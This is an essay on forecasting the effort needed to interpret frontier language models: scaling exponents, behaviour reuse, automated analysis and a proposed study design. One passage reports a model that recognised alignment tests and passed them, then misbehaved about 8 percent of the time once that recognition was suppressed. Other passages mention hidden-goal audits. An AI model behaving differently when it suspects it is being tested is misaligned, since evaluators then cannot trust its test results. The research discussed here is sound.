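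In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a group of features for Dallas activated a group for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours whether or not it succeeds, each success requires about 12 hours of work on average. Even a successful attempt explains only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why heads attend where they do.

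A frontier model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. If the effort grew in proportion to length, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take about 300 hours to analyze, a hundred times as long as a 50-word prompt. Nobody has measured whether effort grows this way, and Anthropic expects longer texts to require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

### A million behaviours

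As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose a frontier model has a million separate behaviours and each takes one researcher-day to explain, which is roughly how long Gao and colleagues took for each of the three circuits they analyzed by hand. At 250 working days a year, explaining all the behaviours would take 4,000 researcher-years.

Those circuits came from weight-sparse models, though, and circuits in ordinary models of similar ability were about 16 times larger. If effort grows as a power α of circuit size, the total becomes

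researcher-years = 1,000,000 × 16^α / 250

| Exponent α | Days per behaviour | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 16 | 64,000 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 256,000 |
| 2 | 256 | 1,024,000 |

*Illustrative totals, worked out from the formula.*

Different networks could plausibly have different exponents. If every connection takes the same time to describe, effort is proportional to size and α is 1. If the analyst also has to check how each connection interacts with every other, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of connections. 10 connections form 45 pairs, while 160 form 12,720. The exponent would be below 1 if the larger circuit mostly repeated one pattern, as in the modular addition network, where a single formula covers all five frequencies. Redundancy could make effort grow faster than any fixed power, because each additional component doubles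 the number of groups that an analyst might have to remove together.

The exponent can't be determined from the three circuits. The list circuit had almost seven times as many connections to the rest of its network as the quotation-mark circuit, yet each took "roughly" a day. Taken literally, these times imply an exponent close to zero, but they are more likely too approximate to use.

The number of behaviours is even less certain than the exponent, because it depends on what counts as one behaviour. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. An analyst could count these as 100 behaviours, as two or as one. Explaining a million behaviours separately would also not show how they interact.

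Analysts could save a great deal of work if behaviours share components. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. An analyst who has explained how the model finds the opposite of "small" in English has therefore done much of the work for French. Suppose that each time the number of explained behaviours doubles, the time needed to explain the next one falls by 20 percent. If the first behaviour takes an eight-hour day, the millionth takes about six minutes. Explaining all million would then take about 69 researcher-years, compared with 4,000 if each took a day.

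The 20 percent figure is invented. Reuse can also create work, because a component with many uses is harder to describe than one with a single use. But under these assumptions reuse changes the total by a factor of almost 60, so a forecast that ignores reuse could be as wrong as one with the wrong exponent.

### Why existing results can't settle the exponent

Two networks are enough to calculate an exponent, but small errors in the measured times have large effects. If one network takes a day to explain and another, 16 times as large, takes 16 days, the exponent is 1. If each time could be too high or too low by a factor of 2, the true exponent could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and the total in the illustration anywhere from 16,000 to 256,000 researcher-years. The effect of an error in the exponent grows with the difference in size between the models. If a frontier model were a million times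 as large as the toy model, an error of 0.5 would change the forecast by a factor of 1,000.

A systematic error in measured times can leave a growth rate unchanged, because doubling all the times keeps the ratios between them the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated rate of AI progress changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the estimated length of task that a model can handle by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A scaling exponent for interpretability work also depends on ratios, so researchers may be able to estimate it well even with a poor estimate of the hours for any single network.

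An error that grows with difficulty is more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR's harder tasks had gone to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look easier than they are. The same bias is quite likely in interpretability, since the most experienced researchers tend to work on the largest models.

The published successes are also a selected group. Lieberum and colleagues chose easier subjects, Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample. Counting hours only for finished explanations leaves out the networks that analysts gave up on. If analysts give up on large networks more often, the large ones that remain will be unusually easy, and the estimated exponent will be too low.

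Other properties change with size. The AlgZoo networks got wider as their sequences got longer, and larger language models usually have more layers, more heads and more training. These properties may well have opposite effects on difficulty. Random MLPs were easier to estimate when they were wider and harder when they were deeper, so a forecast based only on the number of weights could be wrong about whether the work gets harder or easier.

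Finally, small models lack some behaviours that large ones have. On multiple-choice questions, Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing, compared with 68 percent for the 70-billion version. The smaller model didn't have the skill, so researchers could not have studied this circuit in it. The skill is simple, and Lieberum and colleagues think it appeared only at larger scale mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text. For more complex skills that appear only in frontier models, there may be nothing comparable to measure in small ones.

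### Analysts that keep improving

A forecast in researcher-years assumes that researchers do the work, but since 2025 they have handed more of it to language models. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of tracing and describing attribution graphs in Llama 3.1 8B, except that a person still had to choose the number of groups of features. They tested each description by having a model use it to predict how a group responds to the input or affects the output. On the question about capitals, automatic descriptions predicted effects on the output better than human ones did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65, and predicted responses to the input about as well.

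Patel and colleagues give time and cost figures for one step, grouping and labelling features. This can take one to two hours per graph by hand. With a language model, it cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. At those rates, a million dense graphs would take 500 to 1,000 researcher-years by hand, or cost about $600,000 with a language model.

This greatly reduces the work in that step. In tests, the automatic groups were about as easy to interpret as human-made ones on two automated measures, and the method found the intermediate state or country for 97 of the 100 questions about capitals. But the model tested, Gemma-2-2B, is small, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

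Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model pick out the ten most promising, and read those themselves. They found two interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it named a river. Deciding which graphs matter and whether their labels are right now takes the most effort.

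Agents can take over some of that work too. In *Circuit Oracle* (2026), agents with no special training read attribution graphs and matched or outperformed methods designed for particular tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a word it had been trained to hide.

METR's measurements suggest that AI agents will soon do longer pieces of analysis. In METR's original data, the length of task the best AI models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If analysts' productivity doubled every four months, it would rise 16-fold in 16 months, enough to offset the difference between exponents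 of 1 and 2.

METR's results on task length may well not carry over to interpretability. Task length doesn't measure speed or cost, and METR's tasks are mostly software. The models do worse when the work takes judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Interpretability needs both software skill and judgment, and agents have been weak at choosing experiments that really test a hypothesis.

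Automation may help most with the strictest grade of understanding, because ARC's challenge has a numerical score that a computer can check, as do the tasks on which AI systems have improved fastest. Explaining a circuit so that a person understands it has no such score.

### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers who disagree about the goal of interpretability need different forecasts. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks.

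ARC, on the ambitious side, argues that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It hopes that work on its tiny networks will either lead towards full explanations of large ones or help researchers "reckon with the magnitude of the challenge we face".

ARC wants an algorithm that would explain networks automatically, so researcher-years per behaviour are the wrong unit for its plan. If ARC's conjectures are right, finding an explanation takes no more computation than training the network did, up to a constant factor. The computation needed to explain a frontier model would then have a known upper limit, and the exponent in the illustration would no longer matter. The time needed to invent the algorithm is still unpredictable, as is whether one exists. The work needed to explain small networks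 by hand provides little evidence about either.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year, lists the obstacles, including superposition across layers, self-repair, and persistent approximation errors. Models also now act over many steps and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. The team saw no sign that inherently readable models would become efficient enough for frontier use. It describes full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

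The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly in the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this simple method.

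*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) therefore argues for measuring progress on concrete tasks that stand in for a safety goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarized the hope as detecting 90 percent of the concepts a model uses, 90 percent of the time, and relying on other safety methods for the rest.

This approach makes forecasting much easier, because each project has a limited scope. The DeepMind team aims to limit exploratory work to two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that would test their findings. But partial understanding can leave a result uncertain. In the Sonnet example, the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8 percent. It could also be lower, if the intervention itself caused some of the misbehaviour. The missing 10 percent of concepts may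 also be the ones involved in a rare and dangerous failure.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from major discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had only considered plans that would work within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team argues that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research is faster with feedback at each step. The small number of tiny networks that ARC has explained gives some support to the team's pessimism, though few people have worked on them.

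Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal between these two in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*: by 2027, interpretability should be able to reliably detect most problems with a model. Detecting a problem can take much less work than explaining the mechanism behind it, so the million-behaviour calculation hardly applies, and slow progress on toy models doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. But it is hard to tell how close anyone is, because the goal doesn't specify which problems count or how often a method may miss one. Blind audits would help measure progress. The DeepMind team describes one in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. A series of such audits, covering many kinds of problem and including some models with none, would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

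### A study that could support a forecast

A useful study would change one property of a network at a time and record how long an explanation takes. With two settings for each of five properties, there are 32 designs:

| Property | Two settings | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 or 8 per layer | Keep the size of each head fixed |
| Layers | 1 or 2 | Check that the network uses the second layer |
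| Normalization | With or without | Match accuracy as well as training |
| Redundancy | Ordinary training, or training with random heads switched off | Confirm the difference with joint ablation |
| Task | Two rules for combining shuffles | Check that the network has learned the rule |

The shuffle rules could come from *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. Testing every combination of properties would show whether one property adds more difficulty when another is present. Redundancy, for example, may add little difficulty in a one-layer model but a great deal in a two-layer model, where a backup head's output can depend on an earlier head's output.

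Each design needs many random starting points, since the same design can learn different algorithms. Ten per design makes 320 networks. If two people analyze each network for one day, the study takes 640 researcher-days, or about two and a half researcher-years. At the prices Khan and colleagues reported for their benchmark, an agent could analyze all 320 networks once for less than $600, although these networks would probably take longer than the benchmark's.

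The analysts shouldn't know the task, how the network was trained or which result the organizers expect. Blinding can't be complete, because they will see the number of layers as soon as they open the file. The organizers should assign networks at random, so that stronger analysts don't get the harder ones, and in random order, so that practice doesn't make the last designs look easy.

Timing should end when an explanation passes a fixed test on new inputs. In a reasonable test, the analyst would predict the network's mistakes and the effects of removing several components together. ARC's comparison with sampling could serve as a second, stricter test. If an analyst runs out of time, researchers should record "more than five days", for instance, instead of leaving the network out. Statisticians have standard methods for such incomplete times, which they developed for medical trials in which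 some patients are still alive at the end.

Comparing networks of two depths can show that depth matters, but measuring how fast its effect grows requires a longer series. Suppose networks with 1, 2 and 4 layers take 2, 4 and 12 hours to explain. Effort could grow as a power of depth, or each extra layer could multiply it by the same factor. Both rules fit these times to within 15 percent, but for eight layers the first predicts about 27 hours and the second about 130. Researchers should publish their predictions before they analyze the largest networks, because someone who has already seen the answer can easily choose the rule that fits.

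A rule that passed this test should then be tried on a language model. The versions of GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm would be a good start, because they come in four sizes. Researchers could record how many hours it takes to reverse-engineer a behaviour in the three smaller sizes, use the rule to predict the hours for the largest, and measure the error.

The same study would also measure how fast agents improve as analysts if the organizers kept some networks secret and tested each new generation of agents on them. That measurement would replace the guess that the agents' productivity doubles as fast as the length of the tasks METR finds they can complete.
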